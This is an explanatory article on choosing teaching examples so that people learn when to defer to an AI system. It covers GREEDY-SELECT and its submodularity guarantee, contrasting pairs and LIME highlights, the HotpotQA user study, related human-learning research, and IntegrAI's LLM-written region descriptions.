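A user who always defers to the AI starts with three errors, all on football. The music lesson doesn't help this user, who already relies on the AI for music, but one football lesson removes all three errors. The best single example for one user is therefore useless to the other, even though the AI and the questions are the same.

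The example also shows why the rule about ties is useful. The user and the AI are both right on M2, so the decision there doesn't affect the loss. But if ties went to the user, M2 would be an exception within the music region, and a lesson with α = 1 could not cover all three music questions.

### How close the greedy choice comes to the best one

Checking every possible teaching set soon becomes impractical. There are about 1.2 quadrillion ways to choose 9 examples from 200, even before considering the size of each region. Greedy selection needs only nine rounds, each checking at most 40,000 pairs of example and γ. But an example that looks best at first may be a poor choice for the final set.

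For α = 1, Mozannar and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. If D_m is the greedy set and D* the best possible one, then

L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅),

where L(∅) is the loss with no teaching and e is about 2.718. In other words, the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction in loss. Suppose an untaught user and the AI make 100 errors together and the best teaching set would leave 20. The greedy set is then certain to leave no more than 49, and it may do much better.

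The proof depends on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. Let F(X) = L(∅) − L(X) be the reduction in loss from a set of lessons X. F is submodular if adding a lesson to a set never increases F by more than adding it to any subset of that set. For the user who never defers, a lesson on all three music questions removes two errors if it comes first, but none if it follows another lesson that covers the same questions.

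Perfect consistency (α = 1) guarantees this property. Every lesson that covers a question then gives the best decision for it, so lessons never contradict each other or do harm. The benefit of a teaching set is therefore the total benefit on the questions its regions cover, with each question counted once even where regions overlap.

At any point, adding all m examples of the best set would close the gap between the current loss and L(D*). Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those examples would close at least 1/m of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice lowers the loss at least as much as that one. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/m) of the gap. After m rounds, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so greedy selection closes at least 63% of it.

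This argument fails without perfect consistency. Suppose the user who never defers learns the lesson from M1 with γ = 0.15, which wrongly includes F1. This music lesson corrects two errors and causes a new one. A football lesson would have been useless at the start, but now it can override the music lesson on F1 and remove an error. The music lesson has therefore raised the football lesson's value from zero to one, the opposite of diminishing returns.

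Real systems rarely have perfectly consistent regions. An AI that is right on 95% of geography questions still makes scattered errors, and a region with α = 1 must leave out every such question that the user would have answered correctly. The regions could become so small that a user would need many lessons to learn that the AI is usually right about geography. A lower α allows this broader lesson but loses the guarantee, which in any case applies only to the questions used for the selection and to a learner who follows the model exactly.

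A fast method that always finds the best set is unlikely to exist. Mozannar and colleagues prove that a more general version of their problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Such results are common in machine teaching, the study of how to choose training examples for a known learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) notes that even simple teaching problems include set cover, the problem of finding the fewest groups that together contain every item on a list. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) shows the connection for a learner who chooses between possible rules. Its proof turns each group into a teaching example, so a fast way to find the smallest adequate teaching set would also solve set cover. That paper, too, uses a greedy algorithm with a guarantee based on submodularity.

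### Other ways to select examples

Mozannar and colleagues compared their algorithm with four alternatives. The simplest is random selection, which tends to repeat common topics and miss rare ones. K-medoids divides the questions into k groups by similarity and takes the most central question from each. It therefore covers the subject matter well, but its choices don't depend on whether the AI or the user gets those questions right.

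LIME, a method from 2016, explains a model's answer by removing words from the input and measuring which removals change the output most. It selects examples that together include many of the words that matter most to the model. These examples may show well what the model responds to, but they don't show whether its answers are right, because a word can matter just as much to a wrong answer. The last alternative, AI-Behavior, greedily chooses examples that would help a learner predict the AI's errors from the most similar example, but it doesn't account for what the user can do alone.

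With the six questions, a random first choice has a 50% chance of being about the topic the user needs to learn about. K-medoids with two groups would probably choose one question about each topic. AI-Behavior would also choose one of each, because a learner who had seen only a music question would expect the AI to be right about football too. Either set would teach both users everything they need, but each user would need only half of it. This matters more when a system has dozens of strong and weak topics and the user has time for only ten examples.

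In simulations with α = 1, GREEDY-SELECT did clearly better than all four alternatives. The difference was smaller at α = 0, where each lesson could cover a wider region and GREEDY-SELECT needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy.

### Results with simulated learners

For these simulations, Mozannar and colleagues used embeddings of the passages to divide the HotpotQA questions into 15 topics. They gave a simulated AI and a simulated user a random error rate on each topic. The simulated users learned exactly as the mathematical model assumes, except where the researchers added noise. The results show how well the algorithm works if the theory of learning is right, and what happens when the teacher lacks information about the user.

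The table shows the accuracy gap, after 30 examples, between the taught user and the best possible rule, which picks whoever has the lower error rate. Each gap is an average over ten random sets of error rates. The experiments used α = 0, so the guarantee does not apply.

| Condition | Gap to the best rule (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Full information about the user | 6.4 |
| User's prior rule unknown | 6.9 |
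| User learns each region's size inaccurately | 9.7 |
| User's errors unknown | 13.5 |
| Prior and errors unknown, sizes learned inaccurately | 15.1 |
| No teaching, user follows the prior rule | 16.7 |
| No teaching, user never defers | 19.8 |

With full information, teaching closed about 60% of the gap left by the prior rule. Not knowing the prior made almost no difference, because thirty lessons on 15 topics leave room for some that the user didn't need. The prior mattered in the example with six questions because the user had time for only one lesson, and the prior determined which lesson was useful.

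Not knowing the user's errors did much more damage, because the algorithm then replaced them with coin flips and was often wrong about who should answer a question. The 13.5-point gap also varied a lot (±5.1 points), and it is not clear that these lessons helped compared with the prior rule. But accuracy hardly fell when the researchers' estimates of the user's error rate on each topic were off by as much as 25 percentage points, so a few test questions per topic might be enough to choose good lessons. When Mozannar and colleagues later taught real people, however, they selected the examples without knowing either the prior or the errors.

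The simulated user mostly needs to learn where to rely on the AI more. According to the paper's parameters, the user was wrong 67% of the time on average and the AI 50%, but the user initially deferred only on topics where their own error rate was above 90%, about a fifth of all topics. The paper's text describes the opposite setting, in which the user is more accurate than the AI but defers too often. The results might differ for an expert who trusts the AI too much.

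Fewer examples may be enough when the regions are simple. In another simulation, a real image classifier worked with a simulated expert who recognised six of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed at the other four. At first, the expert ignored the AI only when its stated confidence was below 50%. Four examples, again with α = 0, raised the team's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

Real question-answering systems may not have such regions. Mozannar and colleagues examined the errors of SAE-large, one of the best models on HotpotQA at the time, and found only a few small regions where it tended to fail, which is partly why they used a simulated AI with clear strengths and weaknesses. No method of choosing examples can teach users a pattern that doesn't exist, and finding describable weaknesses in real models became a separate research problem.

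### How people learn from examples

The assumption that people decide by recalling similar cases has some support in cognitive science. Mozannar and colleagues cite *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017), which studied choices between virtual slot machines. People may choose by keeping a running average of what each machine has paid, or by remembering particular past plays. A model that drew a single past play from memory fitted the choices of all 20 participants better than a running-average model did.

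In a second experiment, each play came with a unique picture. The researchers occasionally showed one of these pictures again and asked whether participants recognised it. Participants were then more likely to return to the machine from that play if they had won and to switch if they had lost, even though the play was 39 rounds old on average. The effect was about as strong as that of a payout two or three rounds earlier. One remembered example can therefore affect a decision much later, as teaching by example requires.

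But the model in the slot machine study selected memories mainly by how recent they were, and Bornstein and colleagues say that how people select them in richer situations is an open question. A nearest-neighbour learner always recalls the most similar lessons, regardless of their order. A real user might instead recall the latest example or a particularly silly mistake. People may also disagree with an embedding about which questions are alike. An embedding could rate two questions as similar because both are about passages on rivers, even if one requires arithmetic and the other only a name.

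The model also assumes that a single example completely replaces the user's prior belief inside a region and changes nothing outside it. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people instead revised their beliefs slowly and carried some of them over to other tasks. A series of examples chosen to show failures could therefore make users distrust the system on topics where it is good, and GREEDY-SELECT cannot account for this.

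Limited memory may change which examples are best. Patil, Zhu and colleagues, in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used a standard psychological model in which people compare a new item with remembered ones. If S₁ and S₀ are its total similarities to the remembered examples of two categories, the chance of choosing category 1 is

(b + S₁)^s / [(b + S₁)^s + (b + S₀)^s].

Here b is a constant for irrelevant memories, and s reflects how many examples a person can recall before deciding. When s is very high, the person almost always chooses the more similar category, as in the vote that GREEDY-SELECT assumes, but when s is low, examples from the wrong category sometimes determine the choice.

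The task was to sort lines into two categories by length after 20 training examples. Lines close to the boundary could belong to either category, so even a perfect learner would be wrong 21.6% of the time. The researchers calculated the expected error for different training sets:

| Training examples | Limited memory | Nearly unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
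| Spread out from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Bunched close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

A learner with nearly unlimited memory does equally well with examples near the boundary or far from it. A learner with limited memory does even worse with examples bunched close to the boundary than with random ones, because lines of similar length from opposite categories are easy to mix up. When Patil and colleagues tested the training sets on 600 people, the set designed for limited memory, with its examples far from the boundary, worked best.

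This may be a problem for contrasting pairs, which are deliberately taken from the edge of a region. The comparison isn't exact, because the participants saw one line at a time and learned only whether they had sorted it correctly. A user who sees two questions side by side, with an explanation of how they differ, may be less likely to confuse them later. It may be safest to use a typical question as the main example and the pair only to show the region's limits. But GREEDY-SELECT does not prefer typical questions and may choose any question whose region reduces the loss.

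People also don't rely on remembered examples alone. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, a review of experiments, concludes that neither theory explains all the evidence. People tend to use rules when items are easy to confuse, such as lines of different lengths, and remembered examples when items are distinctive, such as words and objects. Questions with their own passages are distinctive, which favours the nearest-neighbour model. However, Mozannar and colleagues asked the people they taught to write down a rule after each example and let them consult these rules during the test. Someone who has written "good at soccer but not other sports" can apply that to a new question without remembering the example. The range of questions they apply it to then depends on what they mean by "soccer", and the γ that the algorithm calculated matters only if it roughly matches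 that range.

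## Teaching with contrasting pairs and highlighted words

If an AI system wrongly answers a question about which of two shrubs grows in Mexico, it may be bad at botany, at geography or at comparing two things, or it may have made a one-off mistake. A user cannot tell from a single failure how far to generalise, however well an algorithm has chosen it. This problem doesn't arise in the mathematical model of the learner, where the user picks up the right similarity threshold, γ, along with each lesson, but real users never see γ. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add two more questions to each teaching example, to show where the lesson still applies and where it stops.

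### How the edge of a region becomes a pair

The contrasting pair comes from the edge of the region that GREEDY-SELECT chose. It consists of the nearest question outside the region, whose similarity to the teaching example is exactly γ, and the farthest question inside it.

In the earlier example with six questions, the best region around M1 had γ = 0.2 and contained all three music questions. The pair consists of M3, a music question with a similarity of 0.7, and F1, a football question with a similarity of exactly 0.2. M3 shows the user that the lesson covers more than questions just like M1, and F1 shows that it doesn't extend to football. Similarly, in the experiment's instructions, the first two of the three examples are meant to help users broaden the theme of their rule, and the third is meant to help them restrict it.

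Mozannar and colleagues state that the two questions must call for opposite decisions. This is true when α = 1 and each region is as large as it can be without including an exception, as in their experiment with people, but it isn't always true of looser regions. With γ = 0.15, the region around M1 includes F1 and leaves F2 just outside. F1 and F2 are both football questions that the user should answer alone, so the pair contains no contrast.

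The algorithm also compares each of the two questions with the teaching example, but doesn't compare them with each other. Two questions on the edge of the same region can be on opposite sides of it, up to about twice as far from each other as from the teaching example. So they may differ in many ways besides the one that matters, and research on how people learn concepts suggests this is a drawback.

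### Near misses and comparison

In 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston showed that well-chosen counterexamples could help a computer program learn what an arch is. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2021) describes an arch in this toy world as two pillars with a gap between them and a roof on top. A tower of blocks is not an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that a learner can't tell which differences matter. Two touching pillars with a roof on top are a "near miss" because they lack only the gap, so the learner can conclude that an arch needs one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, which covers the method, stresses that the learner gets something definite from a single example, without needing thousands of trials.

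Comparing similar things helps people understand them. Rabold and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that a light bulb is easier to explain by contrasting it with a candle than with a cat. In *Structural Alignment and Linguistic Contrast Help Children Learn a Key Principle*, children aged five to seven compared a sturdy model building with a diagonal brace to a wobbly one with a horizontal bar. For some children the two buildings were otherwise very similar, while for others they looked different overall. All the children agreed on which building was strong. When they later had to repair a building, about twice as many used a diagonal piece in the group that had seen the similar pair as in the other group.

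What people notice also depends on whether the two items belong to the same category. According to *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, comparing them draws attention to their similarities if they do and to their differences if they don't. A lesson by Mozannar and colleagues includes both kinds of comparison, since the teaching example belongs to the same category as one of the added questions but not the other.

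Comparing different categories helps most when they are easy to confuse and may not help at all when they are obviously different, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Adaptively triggered comparisons enhance perceptual category learning*. Few users would need to see a football question to know that a lesson about plants does not apply to football. But if the AI is good at football and bad at basketball, a user who has seen only a football question might well write "good at sports", and seeing a basketball question would correct that.

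A near miss can be the most similar real example from the opposite category, or an artificial one made by changing an example just enough to move it into that category (*Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses*, 2023). Mozannar and colleagues select real questions. An edited question would isolate one difference more cleanly, but the teacher would have to run the AI on it and check whether its answer was right.

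Researchers already write such edited questions to test language models. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test items that usually changed the correct answer. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. A model counts as consistent only if it is right on every version. On ten datasets, models did worse on the edited items than on the original tests, by up to 25%. A contrast set can expose a weakness but can't prove that a model is reliable, because nobody can write every possible variation. The results also show that a model can be right on one question and wrong on another that looks almost the same to a user.

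### How LIME scores words

The lessons also contain highlighted words, which Mozannar and colleagues chose using LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain an individual output of any classifier without looking inside it. For a text, it works as follows:

1. List the words in the text x, and treat each as either present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many variants of the text, often thousands, by deleting words at random.
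3. Run the classifier on each variant z and record f(z), the probability it gives to the output that needs explaining.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Pick a small number of words that best account for the changes in f.
6. Fit a linear formula g, which adds up a score for each of these words that is present, so that Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² is as small as possible.

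Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a text is about plants. Its confidence falls to 30% without the word "shrub", to 80% without "native", and to 20% without either. The formula 0.2 + 0.6 × shrub + 0.1 × native fits all four results, where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if removed. "Shrub" therefore gets a score of 0.6 and "native" a score of 0.1, and an interface could highlight "shrub" more strongly.

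The fit is rarely this good. In "not bad", the effect of "not" depends on the word after it, and a sum of separate word scores can't express that. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to produce a faithful explanation when a classifier is this non-linear even for small changes to the text. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's procedure has its own sources of uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

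Even a faithful score shows only that a word influences the output, which may still be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training texts, almost always in those about atheism. In this case, readers can spot the flaw at once from the highlights because they already know what a good reason would look like.

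In the HotpotQA experiment, each lesson listed the ten words with the highest LIME weights in the region around the teaching example. For a lesson on plants, they included "shrubs", "species" and "flower". These words could help users recognize the topic, but there was no faulty reasoning for them to reveal, because whether the simulated AI was right depended only on the topic of the passage.

### A lesson in four steps

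For each teaching example, the user goes through the following steps:

1. **Answer.** The user reads the passage and the question, then either selects an answer in the text or lets the AI answer without seeing what it will say.
2. **Feedback.** The screen shows the correct answer and the AI's answer. The published algorithm also includes the recommended decision, to defer or not.
3. **Highlighted pair.** The user sees the two contrasting questions, with important words highlighted, and the ten words for the region.
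4. **Written rule.** The user writes a sentence about the topic and how well the AI handles it. The instructions give the example "The AI is good at answering questions about politics".

Research on education guided this design, especially findings on the value of feedback and of helping learners remember a lesson.

### The HotpotQA experiment

Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 US crowdworkers and randomly assigned them to three groups of 50. After a short tutorial, the first group received nine of these lessons and then answered 15 test questions without feedback.

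The second group learned with LIME only. Its members answered nine questions chosen by LIME's selection method, saw the highlights and the results, and wrote a rule for each. They then looked at nine more examples with highlights, without answering them. They saw no contrasting pairs and no lists of words for a region. During the test, both taught groups had to decide whether to use the AI's answer before they could see it.

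The third group received no teaching, but its members could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding. Mozannar and colleagues note that this gave them an advantage over the taught participants.

All three groups worked with the same simulated AI. It was always right on some of 11 topics, such as plants, films and football, and always wrong on the others. Each participant's test had seven questions that the AI answered correctly and eight that it got wrong. The score was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the correct answer is "1978" and the user selects "in 1978", half of the selected words are correct and nothing is missing, so the F1 is 67%.

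| | Taught with pairs | Taught with LIME only | Untaught, could see AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on questions users answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| F1 on deferred questions | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions deferred | 55% | 45% | 49% |
| Correct AI answers used | 60% | 47% | 61% |
| Wrong AI answers used | 51% | 44% | 39% |

The last two rows are approximate and were calculated from the others. People taught with pairs deferred to the AI on about 8.3 of the 15 questions on average. The AI was right on 50.7% of those, or 4.2, which is 60% of the seven questions it got right overall. The other 4.1 are 51% of the eight it got wrong.

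Overall, people taught with pairs scored 5.3 points higher than the LIME group but only 0.6 points higher than untaught people who could see the AI's answers. A later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), reports a 5% improvement from the method, which matches the comparison with the LIME group. Teaching took about ten extra minutes and made people hardly any faster at the test.

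The taught group's best result was an F1 of 67.6 on questions that people answered themselves, 10 points above the untaught group and 10.7 above the LIME group. Both differences were statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that teaching helped people recognise when to answer on their own, but not when to defer to the AI.

The 10-point difference from the untaught group has other possible explanations. Mozannar and colleagues point out that untaught participants could work out an answer, see that the AI agreed, and press its button because that took less effort than selecting the text. They offer this as one reason the untaught group did better on deferred questions. It would also have made that group look worse on the remaining questions, because many of its easiest correct answers would have counted as deferred.

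The comparison with the LIME group avoids this problem, since neither group could see the AI's answers. But people taught with pairs deferred more often, and they may have handed over the questions they found hardest. This would raise their score on the rest even if they knew nothing about the AI.

Their choices don't suggest that they knew much about when to defer. The AI's F1 on the test is 46.7, so someone who deferred at random would have the same score on the deferred questions. The taught group's 50.7 has a 95% confidence interval of ±4.7 points, so it is not clearly better. A user who answers 60% of questions correctly alone and defers on exactly the right topics would get about 79% overall. The experiment did not measure how people do without the AI, so it cannot show that any of the three groups benefited from it.

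### Accurate rules that people did not follow

The written rules show more directly what people learned. Because the AI's strengths depended only on topic, an accurate rule had to name the topic and state whether the AI was good or bad at it. Mozannar and colleagues read the rules without looking at the test scores and judged that 25 of the 50 people taught with pairs had learned the right lessons, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group, a statistically significant difference.

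Of the other 25 people taught with pairs, 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "The AI isn't good at comparing media release dates" after an example about films. That conclusion is understandable from a single question, but a pair should prevent this kind of mistake. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, 9 points more than those with inaccurate ones. But the experiment could not assign people to write good rules, and those who read more carefully would probably both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The scores by question type fit this explanation quite well. On questions they answered themselves, people with accurate rules scored 73.9, compared with 60.6 for the others. On deferred questions, where knowing the AI's limits should matter most, they scored 53.4, compared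 with 50.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An accurate rule was not enough to produce good decisions. By the same calculation as before, people with accurate rules still used about 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 55% for people with inaccurate rules, even though they could see their rules on the screen and the AI was always wrong on the topics in question. Two of the 11 topics did not appear in the lessons, but they made up only about a tenth of the test, so they can't explain much of this reliance on wrong answers. Mozannar and colleagues note that people often did not follow their own recommendations. Some may have preferred a quick guess from the AI to reading a passage, and others may have failed to recognise a topic when they met it again.

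### Earlier attempts to teach people about a model

In an earlier experiment on questions about pictures, people learned much more about when to expect errors. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) recruited 280 crowdworkers to predict the behaviour of a 2016 model. Each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures. For the first 50 pictures, some workers learned how the model had done after each prediction. The last 50 were a test without feedback.

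Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and they were correct for 63% of the pictures without feedback and about 76% with it. Others predicted its exact answer, and they were correct 21% of the time without feedback and 51% with it. The model had patterns that were easy to spot, such as a tendency to answer "no" when asked whether it was raining and difficulty counting people.

Some workers also saw explanations, such as maps showing which parts of the picture most influenced the model. These explanations made no significant difference, whether or not the workers had received feedback. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) later found that explanations did help people anticipate a different system's failures, so the result may depend on the explanation and the model.

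Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave people much more practice than Mozannar and colleagues did. Their training covered seven questions with 50 pictures each, though later papers describe it as seven examples. Each worker saw 50 cases of one narrow type, while the HotpotQA participants saw one teaching example for each of nine topics, plus the pairs. The earlier experiment shows that people can learn a model's habits from feedback alone, but it did not test whether they could apply what they had learned to a new question.

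Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, used what a model had learned to teach people to tell real hotel reviews from ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple word-based model could do this with 86% accuracy. In the first of three experiments, each of 480 people received no training, written guidelines, ten examples with highlighted words, or both guidelines and examples.

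People were right about 60% of the time after every kind of tutorial, somewhat more often than without training, although the difference was clear only for the guidelines and for randomly chosen examples. Examples selected to cover the model's most important words, or to repeat them at intervals, were no better than random ones, so a clever selection method may not make a large difference. But these algorithms chose words that mattered to the model and, unlike GREEDY-SELECT, took no account of what users already knew.

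The tutorials also could not teach people when the model was wrong, because it had classified all ten examples correctly. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the model's even higher accuracy on its training data. A user who sees no mistakes in the tutorial may conclude that the model makes none.

In interviews with 16 students, all 12 who had seen selected examples were confused about why some highlighted words counted as signs of a fake review, and seven of them mainly memorised words or matched patterns. One of the confusing words was "Chicago", which apparently counted because people who imagine a stay tend to mention the city instead of particular places. Without that explanation, it is hard to know whether "Chicago" would help identify a fake review of a New York hotel.

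Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied this kind of confusion with 300 people. In product reviews, "problems" can be a sign of a positive opinion and "fit" a sign of a negative one, because people mention fit mainly when something does not fit. People could give the right answer from a chart of how often each word appeared in positive and negative reviews, but they did not find the chart understandable or trustworthy. Results were best when the chart came with real reviews or common phrases, both positive and negative. Readers can understand a list of words like "shrubs" and "flower" without such examples, but the words linked to a real model's errors may be as puzzling as "fit".

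Finding a tutorial useful is also poor evidence of having learned from it. Lai and colleagues found that 90% of people who received both guidelines and examples considered them useful, a higher share than for any other tutorial, but these people were no more accurate than the other participants.

### Whether the contrast itself helps

The HotpotQA experiment cannot show whether the contrasting pairs led to the better rules. The two taught groups differed in how the researchers selected their examples, how many examples they saw, and whether they received pairs and lists of words. The lists alone could explain much of the difference. Someone who sees "plant", "species" and "flower", and a sample sentence like "The AI is good at answering questions about politics", can write an accurate rule without looking at the pair.

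*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) comes closest to testing contrast separately. Hase and Bansal measured how well people could predict the outputs of two models, one that judged whether a film review was positive and another that judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Because the examples were the same, any improvement would come from the explanations or the extra practice.

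One type of explanation showed a small set of changes that would reverse the model's output, much like a near miss. Across this test and another that used edited cases, it lowered students' accuracy by 1.9 points for film reviews and raised it by 5.3 points for income. The 95% confidence intervals were ±13 and ±10 points, so the experiment found no benefit but could easily have missed a useful one. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points for income but only 1.0 for film reviews. Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

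This result may not apply to teaching reliance, because the students had to predict what a model would say, while a user of a question-answering system has to predict whether its answer will be right. The edits also showed which words would change one output, whereas the pairs in the HotpotQA lessons showed the limits of a topic.

Other studies of contrast don't fill the gap. Rabold and colleagues asked people which explanations they preferred but didn't test what they learned. *AIDE* (2024) tested a method that explains a model's output with supporting and opposing examples, but its study had only 33 participants and no control group. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) examines explanations that contrast the AI's suggestion with the choice a person would probably make, rather than one example with another.

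A direct test would give everyone the same teaching examples and vary only whether they also see the pair, the list of words, both or neither. It should include topics that are easy to confuse, because the research on comparison predicts the largest benefit there. Some newer methods compare examples inside a group of similar questions with examples outside it to refine a written description of the group (*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, 2025). The user then receives the description instead of having to work it out from a pair.

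### Real errors and fabricated examples

Mozannar and colleagues hid the AI's answers from the taught groups because the answers give people extra information about the AI, and that information would have varied from person to person. Hiding them also removes an ambiguity, since someone who can see the answer might press the button only because they agree with it. These are good reasons, but they apply equally to the untaught group. A fourth group with neither teaching nor visible answers would have shown what the lessons added.

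They used a simulated AI so they would know which rules were correct. With a real model, they could not easily have told that half the participants learned the right rules, or that people did not always follow them. They expect the selection algorithm to work for real models too, although users may need a better way to see what a region contains.

The researchers' own analysis of SAE-large gives reason for doubt, because accuracy barely differed between topics. One group of questions had a clearly lower score, but the researchers could not find a common theme in it. Another group consisted partly of questions about what two people or things have "in common". Users could learn this pattern, but a rule about topics would miss it because the pattern concerns wording.

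Scattered errors are a particular problem for contrasting pairs. Suppose again that a system is right on 95% of geography questions, and that its errors are random and the user would get all the failed questions right. With α = 1, a region would contain about 19 questions on average before it reached an error. The outer question in the pair would then be one of the system's random mistakes, and the user would look for a meaningful difference between two ordinary geography questions. Some people would probably think they had found one. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried their task themselves, they noticed how easy it was to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

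Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could fabricate the AI's answers during teaching to manipulate workers into relying on it in high-stakes settings. In principle, fabricated examples could teach any rule. The researchers believe that their method gives an unbiased overview if the data are genuine. But genuine examples can still mislead users if they leave out a topic on which the system fails. In the HotpotQA experiment, the taught group's F1 on deferred questions was 43.0 for the two topics missing from the lessons and 51.4 for the other nine, though there were too few questions on the missing topics to rule out chance.

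## Describing a model's weak regions in words

Only half of the people taught with pairs in the HotpotQA experiment wrote accurate rules. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and new co-authors therefore gave users ready-made rules. Their method, IntegrAI, finds regions where people rely on an AI system too much or too little, uses an LLM to describe each region in a sentence, and builds lessons around the descriptions. The researchers tested the lessons with real models instead of a simulated AI.

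### Starting from what people already do

When Mozannar and colleagues chose the HotpotQA lessons, they did not know which questions people would get wrong alone or when they would defer to the AI. IntegrAI first collects both kinds of information. People do the task without the AI, which gives a human answer hᵢ for each example. They also do it with the AI but without lessons, and the researchers record r₀ᵢ = 1 if the person used the AI's answer and 0 if not. These records stand in for the user's prior rule, R₀.

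For a study on spotting traffic lights in road photographs, 25 people supplied this information for 400 images. The researchers then trained random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict it for the rest of the roughly 7,000 images, so the lessons were based mostly on estimated human behaviour. They adjusted the predictions to match people's overall accuracy and reliance, but that does not guarantee a match on each type of image.

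IntegrAI then looks for groups of examples where a new rule would improve on the prior one. For a group N, the gain from replacing R₀ with a rule R is

G(N, R, R₀) = Σ (loss under R₀ − loss under R),

where the sum runs over the examples in N. Suppose a group contains 100 maths questions, of which the AI gets 40 right and users get 70 right alone. If users rely on the AI for a random half of them, they make 45 errors on average (30 with the AI and 15 without it). A rule to answer alone would leave 30, a gain of 15. If users already ignored the AI on maths, the gain would be zero and the lesson would waste their time.

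### How IntegrAI finds a region

Each example has a position in an embedding space. For photographs, the researchers used CLIP, a model that gives images and captions comparable embeddings, so a picture of a highway at night lies close to the words "highway at night". A region has a centre c, a radius γ and a list of weights w, one for each dimension. An example with embedding e and AI advice a belongs to the region if

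‖w ∘ ((e, a) − c)‖ < γ,

where ∘ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and the bars stand for length. The weights allow a region to be strict about some features and loose about others. Because the AI's advice is part of the position, a region can also cover only the images in which the AI reports no traffic light. GREEDY-SELECT had to centre each region on an existing question, but here the centre can be any point.

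To keep the regions teachable, each one must contain between a fraction β_l and a fraction β_u of all examples, at least a fraction α of its examples must have the same best decision, and its gain must be at least δ. In one test, the researchers set β_l to 1%, β_u to 20%, α to 80% and δ to 2.

The search works as follows:

1. Start with the prior rule.
2. For each of the two decisions, to use the AI or to ignore it, calculate how much the user would gain on every example by following it.
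3. Look for the region with the highest total gain within the limits, first briefly from many starting points and then at length from the most promising one.
4. Keep the better of the two resulting regions if its gain is at least δ.
5. Add it to the rule and repeat until there are T regions or 2T rounds have passed.

If an example falls into several regions, the majority decides. Outside all regions, the prior rule still applies, as in GREEDY-SELECT.

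Small changes to a region's centre often leave the same examples inside, so a search by small steps would have no indication of which direction improves the region. IntegrAI therefore gives each example a degree of membership between 0 and 1 during the search and replaces the limits on size and consistency with penalties.

The definition of the best decision has also changed since GREEDY-SELECT so that ties go to the user, which makes it harder to teach people to rely on the AI. Suppose the AI gets 95% of a region right and the user gets 70% right. The AI can be strictly better on at most 30% of the examples, because the user is right on all the others. A lesson to use the AI there would be good advice, but it would fail an 80% consistency requirement.

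In tests on new data, mostly with simulated users, ten IntegrAI regions led to slightly fewer errors than ten regions from GREEDY-SELECT without its consistency constraint. The error rates were 17.8% versus 18.9% for traffic lights, and 45.3% versus 46.1% for MMLU. Ordinary clustering did as well as IntegrAI on MMLU.

The researchers also built known regions into simulated data and checked whether IntegrAI could recover them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result expected by chance, it scored 0.17 on MMLU, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. The other methods scored between 0.01 and 0.11. Evidently, a region can reduce errors without matching any category a person would recognise, which makes it hard to describe.

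### Writing and correcting the description

The description comes from an LLM, which receives short texts about the examples, such as image captions:

1. Pick 15 random examples from inside the region and 5 from outside.
2. Ask the LLM for a short summary that fits the inside examples and distinguishes them from the outside ones.
3. Compute the embedding of this summary.
4. Find the outside example most similar to the summary and the inside example least similar to it.
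5. Add both to the lists, ask for a new summary, and repeat for m rounds.

The counterexamples in step 4 are the most likely to expose a bad description. The outside example is a near miss that the current wording might wrongly include, and the inside example is one it might wrongly leave out.

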